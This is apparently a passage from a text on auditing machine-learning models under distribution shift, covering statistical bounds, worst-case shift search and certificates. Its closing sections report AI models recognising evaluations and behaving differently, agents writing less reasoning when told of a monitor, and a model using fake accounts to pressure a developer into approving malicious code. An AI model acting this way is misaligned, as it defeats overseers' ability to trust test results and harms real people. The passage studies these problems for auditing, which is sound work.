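A stricter approach is to assume that the model fails until the data rule this out. The study by Zech and colleagues had only 39 pneumonia cases from Indiana. If a detector found 35 of them, or 90%, its true detection rate could still be as low as 78%. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the declared 85%, it would have to find at least 38. With so few cases, a good detector could easily find fewer than that, and the auditor should then report that the evidence is insufficient, not that the detector is bad.

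Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor ran independent tests on 58 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 95%. To account for this, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, repeatedly resample the test data and measure how far each group's results stray from the original ones. They use the largest deviations to set error margins that hold for all groups at once.

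An auditor can *certify* groups for which the model works well enough, with about a 5% chance in large samples that even one certificate is wrong. The auditor can also *flag* groups for which the model works badly, and limit the expected share of flags that are false. Cherian and Candès used flagging to audit COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with data on 6,781 people. They searched 58 groups defined by race, gender and age for false-positive rates more than five percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The method needs only predictions and outcomes, so a company could supply the data without revealing its model.

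There is also a mathematical limit on tests of constant relations. Such a relation is a form of conditional independence. With Y for pneumonia, E for the hospital and f(X) for the predicted risk, the requirement is

$$Y \perp E \mid f(X)$$

A declared invariance might require that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the hospital provides no further information about who has pneumonia. This is a conditional independence, and the statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a limit on testing for it when the variables are continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the independence holds, it also detects any particular violation at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, which is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

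With a risk score, for example, almost no two patients have exactly the same score, so the auditor has to compare patients with similar scores. This works if the chance of disease changes smoothly with the score, but not if it jumps between nearly equal scores. The remedy is to add an assumption, such as smoothness, or to declare the invariance for a few fixed categories of risk. Using categories makes the test feasible but the claim weaker, because differences between hospitals can cancel out within a category.

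### Searching for the worst shift

Comparing environments can't show the effect of a change that no hospital has made yet. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) estimates such effects from existing data. The auditor chooses which mechanisms may change and by how much, and an algorithm looks for the combination of changes that worsens the model's performance most.

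In the main example, a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from a laboratory test. Half the patients are sick. Doctors order the test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Results average 0.5 for sick patients and −0.5 for healthy ones, with a variance of 1. The model also learns from whether doctors ordered the test, so it predicts that untested patients are probably healthy.

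Suppose the hospital changes how often it tests. If p is the probability that a patient gets a test, Thams and colleagues represent the change by adding a number δ to its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta$$

They let δ range from −2 to 2. The table shows what their equations imply for a model that diagnoses the disease whenever the risk it predicts is above 50%.

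| Change in testing | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 27% | 75% |
| More tests (δ = 2) | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Fewer tests (δ = −2) | 27% | 5% | 61% |
| Tests for healthy patients only | 0% | 100% | 15% |

The worst change within the declared range is ordering fewer tests. The last row shows the worst case if the auditor sets no limits and lets the testing rates for sick and healthy patients change separately. No hospital would adopt that policy, so the auditor has to limit the search to realistic shifts. Thams and colleagues show that an alternative method, which evaluates a model on its worst 20% of cases, can lead to the same policy.

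An auditor can estimate the effect of a shift by *reweighting* old cases. With δ = −2, a sick patient is 0.37 times as likely as before to get a test and 2.7 times as likely to go without one. The auditor counts each tested sick patient as 0.37 patients and each untested one as 2.7, applies separate weights to healthy patients, and recalculates the average error.

This becomes unreliable when a few patients get very large weights, and finding the worst combination of many changes can take too long. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error near the training data by a curve:

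$$\text{error}(\delta) \approx \text{error}(0) + a\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,\delta^2$$

The slope a and the curvature b come from existing data. With several mechanisms, δ is a list of numbers, and known algorithms can quickly find the worst δ within a set distance of zero. The approximation is most accurate for small shifts.

They tried this on a model that predicts gender from artificial photos of faces. The search covered 31 numbers that control how often different people have features such as baldness or lipstick. On average it took 0.01 seconds and found a shift that reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A search based on reweighting took 2.14 seconds and found a milder shift, which reduced accuracy to 88.9%. In a typical result, older women were bald more often and young women wore lipstick less often, which suggests that the model relied on those features. None of 400 random shifts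 of the same size reduced accuracy as much.

The auditor needs only the model's error on each case and records of the variables that may change, not the model itself. If the records show which scanner took each image, the search can cover a change in how often a hospital uses each scanner, but not a new scanner whose images look different from all the old ones. Thams and colleagues warn that a good result can create false confidence if the declared shifts leave out important real-world changes.

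### Certifying a bound

A search may also miss a worse shift within the declared family. A *certificate* removes this doubt, because it is a mathematical proof that the error cannot exceed a stated bound for any distribution in a set. Kang, Li and colleagues, in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, define the set by its *Hellinger distance* from the training data, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If only the sizes of the groups change, from shares p₁, p₂ and so on to q₁, q₂ and so on, the distance H is given by

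$$H^2 = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

Suppose a detector misdiagnoses 20% of portable images and 5% of images from fixed scanners, and 20% of all images are portable. Its average error is 8%. Within a distance of 0.2, the share of portable images can rise to at most 46%, so the average error can't exceed 12%.

Kang and colleagues consider only distributions in which every label is equally common in every group. If the groups are hospitals, pneumonia must be equally common at every hospital. Their method gives no certificate when no such distribution is close enough to the training data. If half of a detector's training images came from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% that Zech and colleagues reported, the nearest distribution with equal rates would be about 0.18 away, so an auditor who allowed a distance of only 0.1 would get no certificate.

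In tests on six datasets, Kang and colleagues' certified bounds were close to the true worst case when only the sizes of the groups changed. Their method can also certify a model when the people within each group change. It requires error statistics for each group but no access to the model's internals.

A hospital may find it hard to judge whether a distance of 0.2 is enough. The auditor can convert it into a familiar change, such as the increase in portable images from 20% to 46%, or compare it with the distance between last year's patients and this year's. If portable images later rise to 60%, the hospital has left the certified set and the 12% bound no longer applies.

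### Choosing what to declare

Even a perfect result covers only the declared shifts. A children's hospital can at least see from the exclusions in the X-ray declaration that nobody has tested the detector on its patients. Stress tests from stakeholders can uncover changes the developer didn't consider. After release, software can raise an alarm when the share of portable images leaves the declared range. An unlisted change may not trigger that alarm, so the hospital also needs to compare the detector's diagnoses with what doctors later find.

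A provider can exploit this limit by declaring only requirements its model already meets. For the invented rule that reads only the token, it could truthfully declare an error below 10% at hospitals A and B and leave out hospital C, where the rule does no better than chance.

One remedy is to require the provider to publish its declaration before testing. The provider could still run private tests first, so the auditor also needs outside-the-box access, which includes the provider's earlier test results. A public authority can also require the system to handle certain shifts, as the United Nations regulation on automated vehicles does for another car cutting in.

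A pass is also less convincing if the provider tried many models. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate model 5% of the time. If a provider tries 20 inadequate models on separate test samples, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The auditor should ask how many models the provider tried, and test the chosen one again on new cases.

### When a model recognizes the test

The difference between a test and real use is itself a distribution shift. An archive may contain only X-rays that technicians considered sharp enough to keep, while a busy ward produces many blurred ones. A hospital can reduce this difference by running the detector on current patients without showing doctors the results, then comparing its diagnoses with the doctors' own.

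Invariance is harder to check in language models, because they may recognize a test and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behavior that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is being tested. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask this of their models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

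A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and the 96% doesn't measure how often the thought changed the model's behavior. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring that. According to cheema, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

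In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

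Good behavior in an evaluation is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training improved or because they recognized that they were being evaluated.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behavior. If the tests represent real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But suppose the model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and that this happens in 96% of the runs. Only the other 40 runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in those cases is 7.2%. AISI's finding does not show that this pessimistic assumption is right, and if the model suspects a test equally often in real use, the results may carry over well. But an auditor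 who doesn't know whether the assumption is right, or how often the model suspects a test in real use, has much weaker evidence than 1,000 clean runs would normally provide.

Auditors can study the problem by giving a model the same task with and without a statement that someone is watching. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told about a monitor. This comparison measures only the effect of the statement, and a model may suspect it is being watched without being told. An auditor with white-box access can also look for signs of suspicion in the model's internal activity, as Anthropic does, but may not find them all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

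Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. AISI still considers it useful, especially when bad behavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it also found that the newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

### Was it the right declaration?

An auditor can confirm that a model meets its declaration even if the declaration was a bad choice. A developer might declare that a model predicts pneumonia deaths accurately at every hospital that sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A model that treats asthma as a sign of lower risk could pass. But if a hospital used that model to decide whom to admit, it could stop sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the declaration would no longer apply there.

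Thams and colleagues add that a model can pass and still be ethically objectionable, for example if it relies on a patient's race in medical images.

To audit the choice of declaration, someone has to find out what people will use the system for, which changes its users expect, and who would suffer from the errors. Owotogbe and colleagues' requirement to involve affected people is especially important here, because a nurse or patient may know about a change that isn't in the test data.

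Parts of this audit are factual. The invented X-ray declaration covers pneumonia rates of up to 40%, but the rate among portable scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards was 41.1%. An auditor who looked at those wards separately would find that the declaration doesn't cover them. If the developer excluded a scanner on the grounds that only one clinic uses it, the auditor can check that too. But leaving that clinic's patients unprotected is a value judgment, so the auditor can only report who made it, what reasons they gave, and whether anyone asked the patients.
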